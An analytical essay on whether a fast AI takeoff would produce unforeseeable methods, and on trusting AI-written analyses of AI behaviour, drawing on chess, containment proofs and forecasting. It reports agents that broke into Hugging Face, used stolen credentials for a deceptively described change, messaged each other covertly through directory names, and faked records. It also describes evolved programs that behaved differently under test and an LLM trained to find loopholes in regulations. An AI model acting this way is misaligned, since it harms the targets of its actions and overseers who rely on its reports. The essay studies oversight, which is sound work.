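# Whether a fast AI takeoff would produce strategies humans would not think of, and what that means for trusting AI-based analysis

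## The argument and the terms it uses

Many arguments about the risks of advanced AI assume that a system far more capable than the people who built it would pursue its goals in ways those people had not thought of. If that is right, they cannot judge its behaviour by looking for tricks they already know, and they may have to use other AI systems to analyse what it is doing. They would then have to decide when the evidence justifies relying on an analysis they could not have produced themselves.

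Suppose a company has run a large group of AI agents for several days. (An agent is a program that runs on a language model and uses software tools to take many steps without a person approving each one.) Another AI system reads the agents' logs and reports that nothing is wrong. An employee must then decide whether to believe the report, without enough time to read the logs.

Something close to this happened in the summer of 2026. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing on a hacking benchmark broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Three outside investigators, from the evaluation group METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research, then spent six days at OpenAI trying to establish what the agents had done and why. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes about 1,300 transcripts,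 most of them extremely long, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had left for one another. The investigators gave most of the reading to other agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators "had to defer to these agents to a substantial extent in practice".

One episode shows what deferring to an AI's analysis can mean. An agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository, with a description that made the change look harmless. The analysis agent that wrote up the episode did not say clearly that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent, asked by the investigators to review the matter, suggested that the first write-up may have overstated the concern, because other agents had approved the change. The investigators disagreed with both agents, and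 knew enough of the facts in this case to do so. They had not been able to read the transcripts of a number of other episodes in their report closely enough to verify the accounts.

### The argument in five steps

Written out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. A takeoff, in which AI passes from roughly human level to far beyond it, would produce systems far more capable than people.
2. Such systems would find methods that people had not thought of.
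3. People therefore cannot check the systems' behaviour against a list of known dangers.
4. They must lean instead on AI-based analysis, meaning assessments that AI systems produce.
5. That analysis is open to the same doubt as the behaviour it describes.

Prominent people in the field have argued for parts of this. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* quotes Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team and wrote in 2023 that people would not be able to reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves. It also quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who expects a superhuman AI system to have a radically wider range of actions open to it, including ways of hiding what it does. Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at Anthropic, describes the circularity at the end of the argument. He writes that AI systems able and empowered enough to help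 much with safety would also be in a position to disempower humanity, so people would already need a good deal of alignment (getting a system to do what its user wants) to use that help safely.

The steps in the argument need different kinds of support. Whether a fast takeoff will happen is an empirical forecast, but a takeoff would by definition leave AI systems far more capable than people. The claim that these systems would use methods people had not foreseen is partly conceptual. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, calls this condition "cognitive uncontainability" and ties it to problems where more computing power keeps yielding better solutions. Tic-tac-toe is not such a problem, because a person can work through every line of play, so no amount of intelligence will produce a surprising move. How much of the real world is like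 tic-tac-toe, and how often AI systems come up with something nobody had listed, are empirical questions.

A list of forbidden methods necessarily omits methods that nobody foresaw, but a list of forbidden results can still cover them. The National Law Review suggests that regulators list conduct that must not occur, such as an AI system escaping its permitted environment or misleading its overseers, and leave each firm to show how it prevents it. Overseers can notice a forbidden result without having predicted the method, but they are badly placed to notice that they have been misled. In the July incident, according to the same article, OpenAI did not detect the activity until one of the targets began tracking the attack.

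People may have no good alternative to AI-based analysis for two different reasons: they cannot follow the work, or there is too much of it. In the Hugging Face investigation, the problem was volume. Ryan Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, wrote on X in August 2026 that the agents involved were not generally much more capable than people. Heavy dependence on AI analysis has therefore arrived without a takeoff. More staff and time would reduce this kind of dependence. Wijk and colleagues believe that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors their analysis agents made. Adding staff and time would not help in the same way if people lacked the ability to follow the work.

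The word "must" is also justified only if nobody slows AI development. Greenblatt's statement to Transformer was conditional ("if progress speeds up, you don't have better options"), and Anthropic has itself called for a verifiable global mechanism to slow or pause frontier development.

The conceptual part of the last step is modest. A report by an AI system is a form of AI behaviour, so a reason to doubt AI behaviour in general is a reason to doubt the report. How much to doubt it depends on the particular system. The system may be mistaken, or it may mislead on purpose, and evidence against one possibility may not rule out the other. Wijk and colleagues found a number of errors by their analysis agents. They saw no specific case of lying, but were not confident that they would have detected one.

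### What counts as a takeoff

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), sorted takeoffs by how long they last. A slow one takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, a fast one minutes to days. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to his chapter on the subject, gives the relation he used for the speed:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

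Optimisation power is the effort going into improving an AI system, and recalcitrance is how hard it is for that effort to make the system smarter. If AI systems supply part of the effort, each improvement increases the effort available for the next, so a takeoff can speed up even if recalcitrance does not fall.

The length of a takeoff is hard to measure because the criteria for when one has occurred are generally ambiguous, as Daniel Kokotajlo notes in an analysis for the research group AI Impacts. He examines a test that the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed in 2018, under which a takeoff is slow if world economic output completes a doubling over some four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Kokotajlo applied the general form of the test to historical estimates, looking for any doubling in *n* years without an earlier doubling in 4*n* years or less. He found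 two apparent cases, one between 4,000 and 3,000 BC and a less certain one between 10,000 and 4,000 BC, around the beginnings of agriculture. A takeoff that was fast by Christiano's test would be the first such case in about five thousand years.

A takeoff can pass the test for being slow and still happen quickly. *a slow takeoff might still look fast*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, contains a simple model of why. In the model, AI is a perfect substitute for human labour, total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. The economy first doubles within one year when AI output goes from 100 to 300 per cent of human output, which raises the total from twice human output to four times. Four years before that jump begins, AI output is 1/81 of human output. AI alone therefore almost doubles the total over those four years, and ordinary growth in human output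 completes the doubling. The takeoff counts as slow, even though AI goes from about a hundredth of the economy to about three quarters of it within five years.

A takeoff is fast, as the term is used here, if people and institutions cannot adapt while it is happening. This definition suits the question of trust, which depends on whether people can revise their ways of checking AI systems while those systems are changing. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns of this kind of speed, with challenges arriving far faster than human institutions can handle through their usual deliberation and slow trial and error. An eighteen-month takeoff, moderate by Bostrom's durations, could easily be fast by this standard.

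### AI-based analysis, analysts and checkers

AI-based analysis is any assessment that an AI system produces and people rely on. One use is log review, which the Hugging Face investigation strained. Log review is also done routinely. Transformer reports that before late 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic were already using language models to monitor chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works toward an answer) and to spot attempted misuse. Another use is automated auditing. Anthropic has built agents that try to design evaluations, probe a new model for weaknesses and run open-ended investigations of it, though they have many limitations.

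AI systems also do some of the work of safety research. Given a description and some supervision, current models can write the code for an experiment, run it and plot the results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that success on CORE-Bench, a test in which a model must replicate a published paper's results using its code and data, rose from roughly 20 per cent in 2024 to saturation fifteen months later. Mistakes in research may have wider effects than mistakes in a log review, because developers may use the results to decide how to train the next model.

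The analyst is the AI system whose work or behaviour is in question, and the checker is the person or AI system that examines it. One system can hold both roles. GPT-5.6 Sol was a checker when it read the transcripts of the July agents, and it became the analyst when the investigators, acting as checkers, spot-checked what it had written. The model was also not fully separate from the agents it checked. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 5 per cent of the agents involved in the attack were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol.

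Most of what outsiders know about developers' reliance on AI in late 2026 comes from the developers. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic as its model, Claude, writes more. A frontier developer says in the National Law Review that its model led 26 per cent of its internal research and development tasks by August. OpenAI announced in September that it had an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that people still decide what needs doing. But a company that produces work faster than its reviewers can check it has an obvious reason to automate the reviewing.

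### Predicting a method and recognising it

The claim that a capable system would use methods "nobody would think of" may mean that nobody had predicted the method, or that nobody could see that it works even when given a full description. Writers on the subject often don't distinguish the two. Arbital does, and uses the term "strong cognitive uncontainability" for cases where people do not know all the rules of a domain and might not recognise a solution if told about it in advance. Its example is an eleventh-century reader looking at the blueprint of a modern air conditioner. Arbital adds that people in that position may also be unable to set a low upper limit on how well the system could do.

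Something can be very hard to predict but easy to recognise. Someone who has forgotten a padlock's combination cannot predict it, but recognises it at once when the lock opens. The July agents are an example from AI. OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another, but they communicated by creating directories in a shared software cache and using the directory names as messages. Nobody had closed that channel, yet a reader with no technical training can understand how it worked.

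For trust in AI-based analysis, people's ability to recognise a dangerous method when they see it matters more than their ability to predict it. If they can recognise it, failing to predict it gives them less warning but does not impair their judgement. An AI system can search for such methods and present what it finds for people to evaluate. This works best where a task has clear criteria for success, and less well where quality is a matter of judgement. If people cannot recognise the method, seeing the evidence does not help them, and they have to trust the AI system on other grounds, such as its past record or how its developer trained it.

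People can miss a method that they would recognise if they saw it. Greenblatt writes that the investigators learned of some central parts of the incident, including that the agents had faked actions in their own records, only on their third visit, after OpenAI had supplied a much fuller dataset. He says they reached a decent understanding of many of these parts only on the final day. Nothing they found was beyond human comprehension. The employee with the clean report is therefore in a harder position than one who receives an accusation, because an accusation can come with a passage of the log to read and judge. A report that nothing is wrong offers no such passage, so its value depends on how thoroughly and honestly the AI system searched.

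## Why a more capable agent's methods cannot all be listed in advance

### The chess argument

The usual argument that people cannot foresee everything a more capable system will do comes from chess. The standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* gives the argument in five steps.

1. Suppose that a spectator can predict, in any position and without a computer's help, the move that Deep Blue would make.
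2. In their own games, the spectator can then work out what Deep Blue would do in their place, and do that.
3. The spectator therefore plays as well as Deep Blue.
4. But Deep Blue plays better than the spectator.
5. So the supposition is false, and in some positions the spectator's prediction is wrong.

A spectator who plays worse than Deep Blue might still predict nine of its moves in ten, but some of the wrong guesses must be worse than the moves Deep Blue made. Otherwise, the spectator could play at Deep Blue's level by making the guessed moves.

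A spectator who cannot name Deep Blue's next move can still rule out a huge class of moves. The rules prevent a bishop that starts on a white square from ever landing on a black one, however strong the player. Some moves become easier to rule out as the player gets stronger, since nobody expects a world-class program to miss a checkmate in one. Outside chess, too, people who cannot list an agent's methods may know a good deal about what it cannot or will not do.

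Arbital applies the principle only where perfect play is out of reach, and only to prediction without machine aid. In a comment beneath the entry, a reader objects that a person with a pencil could carry out every step of Deep Blue's program on paper and get its exact move, but grants that this would take an unfeasible amount of time. A second computer running a copy of the program would not need long. Developers do something similar when they run an AI system in a test environment before release to see what it does. However, the system may behave differently elsewhere, and somebody still has to read the test results.

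### Knowing the outcome but not the moves

Deep Blue's programmers could not predict its moves, but they knew it would try to win and could be fairly confident that it would beat most opponents. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* describes how people become less sure of a program's exact actions and more sure of the final outcome as the program gets more capable. The name comes from the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who tried to write a story about a human with amplified intelligence. His editor rejected it, telling him that neither he nor anyone else could write that story.

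A spectator can be more confident about how a chess game will end than about which moves will lead there. Arbital explains this with an imaginary program, RandomBlue. Before each turn, the spectator gives every legal move a probability of being Deep Blue's choice, and RandomBlue picks its move at random according to those probabilities. On any single turn, the spectator's predictions are the same for both programs. Over a whole game, however, the spectator would bet on Deep Blue and against RandomBlue. Deep Blue chooses moves that work together, so if it gives up its queen, it has usually found the follow-up that makes the sacrifice worthwhile. RandomBlue may give up its queen because the spectator rated the move a 2 per cent possibility, and then miss the follow-up.

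An unexpected move from Deep Blue is therefore bad news for its opponent. Ignoring ties, Deep Blue plays the move that it estimates gives it the best chance of winning. An opponent who expected *x* and sees *z* learns that Deep Blue rated *z* above *x*, most likely because *z* is better than the opponent had realised. If RandomBlue plays the same move, it has probably just made a mistake, which is good news for its opponent.

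Even when we know which agent is more capable, we can't always predict the outcome. DeepMind's program AlphaZero clearly outplayed the chess program Stockfish in a 100-game match, though Stockfish's author complained that his program was a year-old version running on poor hardware. Vinding points out in *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* that 72 of the games were draws. Someone who predicted that AlphaZero would win each game because it was the stronger player would have been wrong most of the time.

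Forecasting the outcome also requires knowing what the agent is trying to do. Deep Blue's programmers knew this because they had written the rule it used to choose its moves. When an AI system's aims are in doubt, Vingean uncertainty only lets us predict that the system, if capable enough, will probably get whatever it is aiming at. This is little help to the employee with the clean report, who wants to know what the agents were aiming at.

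Some of an agent's intermediate steps may be easier to predict than its goal. Arbital gives the example of people finding an alien machine with metal pipes and superconducting cables. They could infer that somebody designed it because it moves energy around efficiently, even without knowing what the energy was for. This illustrates instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals need many of the same things to reach them, such as energy. Overseers can therefore watch for an AI system gathering resources it doesn't need, even if they can't say how or why it will do so.

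### Rich and narrow domains

A stronger player has nothing new to find in tic-tac-toe because the game is so small. Two players can fill the nine squares in only 362,880 orders, and many of these games end early or are mirror images of others.

The entry *rich domain* defines a domain as rich to the extent that it is too large and irregular for people to search for all the best strategies, and to the extent that its known workings do not let them put firm limits on what could happen. Chess on paper easily meets the first condition but barely meets the second, because the rules fix what can happen on the board. The entry ranks domains from poorest to richest: noughts and crosses on paper, chess on paper, Go on paper, noughts and crosses in the real world, the human brain, the internet and the real world as a whole. Noughts and crosses in the real world ranks above Go on paper because its players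 have bodies, surroundings and opponents they can influence.

Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* makes the same point with a list of ways to win a real game of chess. A player could annoy the opponent, bribe them with candy, drug them, switch the pieces while they are looking away, pay off the referees or sabotage the cameras. A person wrote this list, so people can think of every method on it, but nobody could show that it is complete. Arbital claims only that almost all real-world domains are rich or, as far as anyone knows, could be, because most things in the world are entangled with many others.

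Engineers can try to make a domain less rich by cutting an AI system's connections to the world, for example by running it on an isolated computer without a rich channel of communication with people. The entry *strong uncontainability* asks how confident anyone could reasonably be, under the best conditions, that this had contained the system. It leaves open whether the figure is nearer 20 per cent or 80 per cent, which suggests how little we can conclude by reasoning about richness without evidence about a particular system.

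In a rich domain, an agent can surprise people without being more capable than they are. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* describes a system that is less competent than a person overall but searches a part of the domain that people find hard to handle. Its strategies could be unpredictable even though they were worse on average. The article suggests that most anecdotes about algorithms doing surprising things fit this description. So a surprising method is weak evidence that a system is more capable than people, and overseers may face unforeseen methods well before a takeoff.

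### Methods that people would not recognise

Every way to win at chess is easy to understand. An eleventh-century reader, in Arbital's example, would find a sketch of an air conditioner harder to understand. An air conditioner depends on the relation between pressure and temperature, and on electricity being able to drive a compressor, and nobody at the time knew about either. The reader lacks that knowledge, not intelligence, and could have followed a plan to cool a house by bringing in cold water from the river and running it over nearby surfaces. Arbital calls an agent with options like the air conditioner "strongly uncontainable".

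In this example, the reader sees only the sketch. Nobody runs the machine or explains it, though either would help. It is useful to sort unforeseen methods into three grades by how much of this help people need.

- Grade 1, obvious when seen: nobody had listed the method, but a competent overseer who sees it understands what it does. Bribing the referees belongs here, and so do the messages that the July agents left for one another as directory names.
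- Grade 2, clear once explained: the overseer does not see at first what the method achieves, but can follow an explanation and check each step of it. Many of AlphaZero's moves are like this. Barak and Edelman (2022), in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, observe that chess experts often cannot say why it made a particular move, but understand the reasoning by the end of the game.
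- Grade 3, not recognised even when shown: the overseer can look at the whole method and still not tell that it works. Any explanation includes claims that they would have to take on trust.

The sketch of the air conditioner is grade 3 for the eleventh-century reader. Teaching that reader some physics could bring it down to grade 2, but they would be relying on the teacher until they had done their own experiments. The grade therefore depends on the method, who is looking at it, and how long they have. An attack on a computer network may be grade 1 for a security engineer and grade 2 for the engineer's manager, but effectively grade 3 if the manager has only ten minutes to decide.

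A method can also be grade 3 when the overseer knows all the relevant facts. Barak and Edelman give the example of a queen sacrifice that works because the player has a good answer to every reply, and to every reply after that. The only full explanation may be a tree of moves that grows exponentially with its depth. Any chess player could check a single branch, but there would be too many branches for anyone to check them all.

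People can often see the result of a grade 3 method, as the eleventh-century reader would have noticed that the house was cool. That is enough if they only want a cool house, but if the method is harmful, people who wait for the result will find out only after the harm has happened.

There are two main arguments for expecting grade 3 methods from advanced AI. The first is that people in the tenth century could not have anticipated the twentieth, even though humans were the same species in both, and it would be a coincidence if the present generation were the first to know all the laws that matter. The second concerns particular domains, above all human psychology, which is complicated and poorly understood, and where people have already found many surprising ways to influence one another.

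The opposing arguments rest on what people already know. Chemists have tested their rules thoroughly enough to be confident that no agent, however clever, will turn lead into gold with non-radioactive reagents. The Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why no alien civilisation has turned up, is also some weak evidence against undiscovered physics that would allow faster-than-light travel, because such travel would make that absence harder to explain.

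These arguments conflict less than they seem to. The historical argument is weaker for physics and chemistry than for psychology, since the tenth century had nothing like modern experimental science. The chemical argument rules out a result, which is the kind of limit overseers can use, but they can't use it to predict how an agent might pursue the results that chemistry allows. An agent could easily be strongly uncontainable in one domain and not in another. It is an open question whether some methods would remain incomprehensible to people however much they were explained, as an air conditioner does to a chimpanzee.

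### The impossibility proofs

Two papers make stronger claims than the chess argument does. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) offers a proof that nobody can "precisely and consistently predict" the specific actions of a system smarter than people, even if they know its final goals. The proof is by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so no person can accurately predict its decisions.

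This proof is the chess argument with "smarter" in place of "better at chess", and it likewise shows only that a person could not predict every decision. It also assumes that anyone who can predict a system's decisions must be as smart as the system, but a less intelligent person could predict them by running a copy of it. Yampolskiy accepts that people can still make statistical predictions that beat chance. He also quotes people who think that much more is predictable. Michael Nielsen argues that the laws of physics let us exclude some possibilities, and Nick Bostrom expects that a superintelligence would spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light.

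Yampolskiy suggests, as a rule of thumb, that the amount of surprise is proportional to the difference in intelligence between the predictor and the system. This fits badly with an example he also quotes from Arbital, in which a weaker system searches where the predictor does not. He concludes that unpredictability "will forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility". That conclusion also requires that some of the unpredicted actions could be harmful, which his proof does not show. For example, a chess program that can only output legal moves is also unpredictable in his sense.

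The other proof comes from the theory of computation. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) builds on the halting problem, which is the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop or run for ever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this correctly for every program and input. The paper shows that a perfect test for harm could be used to do it, so no such test can exist.

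1. Suppose there is a procedure, Harm(*R*, *D*), that always determines correctly whether running program *R* on input *D* will harm people.
2. Take any program *T* and input *I*. Write a new program that runs *T* on *I* and, if *T* ever stops, carries out an operation that harms people.
3. The new program harms people if and only if *T* stops.
4. Applying Harm to the new program would therefore reveal whether *T* stops, for any *T* and any *I*.
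5. Turing showed that no procedure can do this, so Harm cannot exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues extend the argument from programs in general to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent machine could run any program a universal computer can run, on input as complex as the state of the world, and that its programming language contains at least one operation that harms people. They define containing the machine as stopping it whenever it would do harm and letting it act otherwise, which no algorithm could do in every case.

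The proof is sound, but it does not depend on intelligence and applies equally to any ordinary software written in a general-purpose programming language. As Alfonseca and colleagues note in their own definitions, Turing's result means that no method works for all programs. Programmers still check programs despite this limit, and the result leaves open that people can settle the matter for a great many of them. For example, a program that prints one word and stops is plainly harmless.

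The definition of containment is also demanding, because it requires the controller to allow every harmless action. A controller that blocked every action it could not verify as harmless would prevent all the harm, and would fail the definition only because it also blocked some harmless actions. The theorem does not show how much usefulness people would lose with such a controller, which is an important practical question.

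Moreover, an overseer of the program built for the proof could disable the harmful operation without predicting whether *T* ever stops. That operation can be identified because the program was written for the proof. In a real AI system, no operation is labeled as harmful, and a series of individually ordinary steps may add up to an attack. Grade 2 and grade 3 methods pose this problem, which the theorem avoids by assuming that the harmful operation is already known.

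Alfonseca and colleagues are more cautious when they discuss practice. They say that approximate methods could at best make the error rate arbitrarily small, though never zero. They doubt that formal verification, the mathematical checking of software used in applications such as train scheduling, could handle a machine that takes the whole state of the world as its input. This engineering judgement is more informative for an overseer than the theorem, which concerns the worst case among all possible programs and so is compatible with nearly any degree of confidence in a particular one. That confidence has to come from evidence about the particular system and the setting it runs in.

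### How much room there is above human ability

The arguments so far assume that AI systems could become much better than people at the tasks that matter, but that might be wrong for some tasks. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) describe two reasons AI might be unable to do much better than people at a task. The task may be so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, like noughts and crosses, or so hard that even a superintelligence could not do it well. They focus on hard tasks, particularly predicting chaotic systems, in which small uncertainties grow exponentially.

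If an initial error ε₀ doubles every *T* days, then after *t* days it has grown to

ε(*t*) = ε₀ × 2^(*t*/*T*)

Suppose that *T*, the time an error takes to double, is one day. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely then extends the useful forecast by only about ten days, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. A millionfold improvement extends it by about twenty. After roughly ten days, real weather forecasts are less accurate than historical averages for the location. More intelligence cannot remove the problem, because there is always some uncertainty at the scale of atoms, and chaos can amplify it until its effects are visible.

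Heninger and Johnson think chaos in the brain probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour impossible to predict. If so, even a superintelligence would find it harder to manipulate people precisely over long periods. They say many questions about chaos in the brain are unsolved, and they accept that in many other tasks it is possible to do much better than humans.

Commenters on their post point out that an agent can get what it wants from a system without predicting it. People cannot forecast the weather a month ahead, so they build houses that cope with whatever weather comes. An expert pinball player keeps the ball in the parts of the table where they can control it. A capable planner would likewise choose plans that do not depend on long forecasts, but it would have to stay involved. One commenter observes that if an AI system had to keep correcting for chaos to influence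 someone, that person could escape its influence by going on a nature retreat. A plan that needs constant adjustment also gives overseers more chances to notice it.

Barak and Edelman, both computer scientists, extend the point about chaos to strategy. They distinguish work that people can evaluate on its own merits, such as software or a bridge design, from long-term strategies that nobody can assess with confidence until someone has carried them out. They expect AI systems to excel at the first kind of work but to have much less of an advantage in long-term strategy. As a test case, they consider two competing firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and the other run entirely by AI. They doubt that the AI chief executive would win by much, if at all, because the world is too unpredictable to reward plans with many branches.

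Barak and Edelman argue that processing information quickly is not the key to leadership, citing Swedish men's scores on the army's entrance examinations. Chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, and doctors about 1.2. If speed were the key, they argue, chief executives would come from the top 0.1 per cent, about 3 standard deviations above the mean.

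Critics in the Alignment Forum discussion of *AI will change the world but won’t take it over* dispute both parts of the essay's case. One argues that the essay misapplies chaos theory, which describes systems that move within a bounded range of states, so that a forecaster eventually loses all information about where they started. Wealth and technology have been growing for centuries and are nowhere near their limits, so an agent that accumulates them can keep its advantage without foreseeing the details. The same critic thinks that test scores stop being a useful measure at the high end. Another commenter mentions a study of the same Swedish data, which found that chief executives with higher cognitive ability had higher pay and ran larger firms, though the effect was not very large. In any case, differences among Swedish men are weak evidence about a system far outside the human range.

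Barak and Edelman's alternative to relying on an AI strategist still relies on AI. They expect people to keep control with the help of AI systems that have only short-term goals, and they suggest using such systems to monitor other AI systems. People would then have to decide whether to trust the monitors. Barak and Edelman are hopeful about that because verifying an answer is generally easier than finding it, so a complex system could explain its reasoning to a simple checker. In effect, they expect most of the methods that matter to be grade 2 at worst.

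Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that AI is a "normal technology", made a more testable claim in 2025. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people with tools of their own at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Narayanan has also predicted that most human work will become specifying tasks for AI systems and controlling them, which would be difficult if people could not judge most of the systems' methods. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, argues that events have falsified or will soon falsify the predictions about forecasting and persuasion.

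AI systems will probably surpass the best human forecasters soon, but they don't appear to have done so yet. The 2026 essay *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a recent season of the Metaculus Cup, a tournament of about fifty questions on world events. People took the first two places, and an AI system from the company Preseen came third. Fifty questions are too few to separate skill from luck with much confidence, but the result suggests that the system is at least close to the level of top forecasters.

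How far AI could exceed that level is less clear. A 2010 study found that prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3 per cent on sports results and 6 per cent on film takings, which suggests that most of the remaining uncertainty is irreducible. *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, a 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, replies that sports results are unusually hard to predict because leagues deliberately match teams evenly. On the Brier score, which measures the squared error of probability forecasts, skilled forecasters improved on a naive guess by 0.04 points in sports and 0.13 points on Metaculus questions, which are mostly geopolitical.

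The essay then estimates how well the best possible AI could forecast, on a scale where an average person scores 0, professional forecasters 35, the best human team 40 to 50 and a perfect forecaster about 100. Three analogies with past improvements put the AI at 56, 65 or 85. If skilled people in a market gave an event a 50 per cent chance and it then happened, such an AI would on average have given it 54, 56 or 62 per cent. The author calls the calculations napkin maths, done partly with AI help, so the figures are only illustrative. Still, they suggest that an AI system could be the best forecaster in the world and predict the next decade poorly.

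Chess leaves much more room to outperform people. Stafford's *Superhuman intelligence already exists* gives 2882 as the highest rating any human has reached and puts the best programs above 3600. By the standard formula, a player rated 700 points below an opponent can expect to score less than 2 per cent, although ratings for people and programs are only roughly comparable. Some areas of engineering have less room for improvement. Vinding notes that most machines and power plants already run at 15 to 40 per cent of their maximum physical efficiency, so no amount of intelligence could double their efficiency more than a couple of times.

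An AI system could mislead its overseers without being good at forecasting or long-term strategy. A critic in the Alignment Forum discussion describes a company that trains AI systems to write software by rewarding whatever code gets good results in use. The training would favour systems that write good code, but also systems that tamper with logs, fake user reports and hide evidence of trouble, if doing so made the results look better. The critic's wild guess was a 40 per cent chance that this would become a significant problem if developers kept using roughly the techniques of the time. Edelman's main objection was that businesses would have to ignore the danger the critic described.

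This kind of tampering happens on computers, where an agent can try something, see immediately whether it worked, and try again, so chaos gives overseers little protection. The same computers hold the logs that an AI-based analysis has to rely on.

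## Methods AI systems have found that people had missed

Programs surprised their makers long before language models existed. In nearly every recorded case, people either saw at once what the method did (grade 1) or could follow it once someone explained it (grade 2). Understanding took from a few moments to about a month, depending a good deal on whether people could try the method.

### Games and simulated evolution

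In March 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a match against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally next to one of Lee's. Professionals avoided such moves because they let the opponent take solid territory along the side. AlphaGo's network estimated the chance of a human playing there at about one in ten thousand, and some commentators thought the move was a blunder. The stone became useful as the fighting spread across the board, and AlphaGo won the game. Move 37 was grade 2 because professionals did not see its purpose at first but could explain it in ordinary Go terms once they had seen the rest of the game.

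Simulated evolution has produced many surprises. A program makes random changes to a population of designs, keeps the ones that score best on some test, and repeats. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), by Joel Lehman and colleagues, collects researchers' stories about the technique. Virtual creatures that earned points for covering ground grew tall and fell over. A program meant to repair a faulty sorting routine made it return an empty list, which passed the test because an empty list contains nothing out of order. Charles Ofria, who studies small programs that copy themselves, tried to prevent them from evolving to copy faster by testing each mutant separately and removing any that were faster than their parents. The programs evolved to stop copying themselves under test conditions, so they were not removed.

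These methods are grade 1. Each takes a sentence or two to explain, although Ofria first had to notice that his programs were still speeding up and then find out why. The collection cannot show how often evolution produces methods that nobody understands, because researchers tell such stories after working out what happened.

In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut and colleagues at DeepMind studied whether people could learn new chess ideas from AlphaZero. They looked for patterns in the network's internal activity that distinguished the lines of play it preferred from weaker ones, and treated each pattern as a possible concept. They kept those that seemed to be missing from human games and that they could teach to a weaker version of the network by training it on example positions. Four top grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated the concepts, studied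 AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new positions based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions than they had at the start.

The result puts these concepts in grade 2, at least for some of the best players alive, who needed only worked examples to learn them. However, only four players took part, and the researchers had already dropped the concepts they could not teach to the weaker network. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether AlphaZero also uses ideas that people could not learn.

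### Loopholes in simulated regulations

Like the scoring rules of a game, many regulations set thresholds, measurable outcomes and exceptions, and leave part of their purpose unstated. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model trained to raise its score under such rules would find the loopholes without being asked to.

Researchers built 72 simulated environments for training. They based 32 on real regulations with loopholes that people had found and institutions had later closed. They removed the amendments that closed the loopholes and kept them as an answer key. Another 20 environments had planted loopholes, and the last 20 moved those loopholes into invented worlds.

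1. The model in training, a fairly small open-weight model called Qwen3-30B-A3B, reads the regulation, the scoring rules and a list of patches, which are extra rules closing the loopholes it has found so far. It then writes a group of plans in plain language.
2. A second model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, translates each plan into actions from a fixed list, works out the consequences and scores them. The model in training never sees the list of actions or the rules that determine the consequences.
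3. A plan that breaks a patch earns nothing. Any other plan earns the reward *R* = *η* + *q*. Here *η* is 1 if the plan beats the best score so far and 0.5 if it does not, and *q* is the plan's rank within its group, on a scale from 0 to 1.
4. Training shifts the model towards the kinds of plan that earned more than the group's average.
5. A language model turns each successful exploit into a new patch and adds it to the list for the next round.

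The trained model rediscovered 61.25 per cent of the loopholes in the real regulations, as judged by Gemini 3 Flash, and about 91 per cent of the strategies it produced matched something in the answer key. Four other open-weight models rediscovered between 46 and 52 per cent of the loopholes.

Training contributed less to this than the headline figure suggests. The untrained model found 53.75 per cent of the loopholes when the researchers drew the same number of plans from it. All of these loopholes are public, and the model may well have read about many of them. It could not have read about the invented worlds, where the trained model found 52.10 per cent of the loopholes and the untrained one found 60.60 per cent.

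The historical loopholes were also not new, because drug companies and air travellers had been using them even though regulators had missed them. In the airline environment, the model's plan was to book a cheaper ticket that connected through the real destination, skip the last flight, carry only hand luggage and leave the frequent-flyer account off the booking. The plan matched nine of the ten amendments in the answer key, but it is a grade 1 method that many travellers already know.

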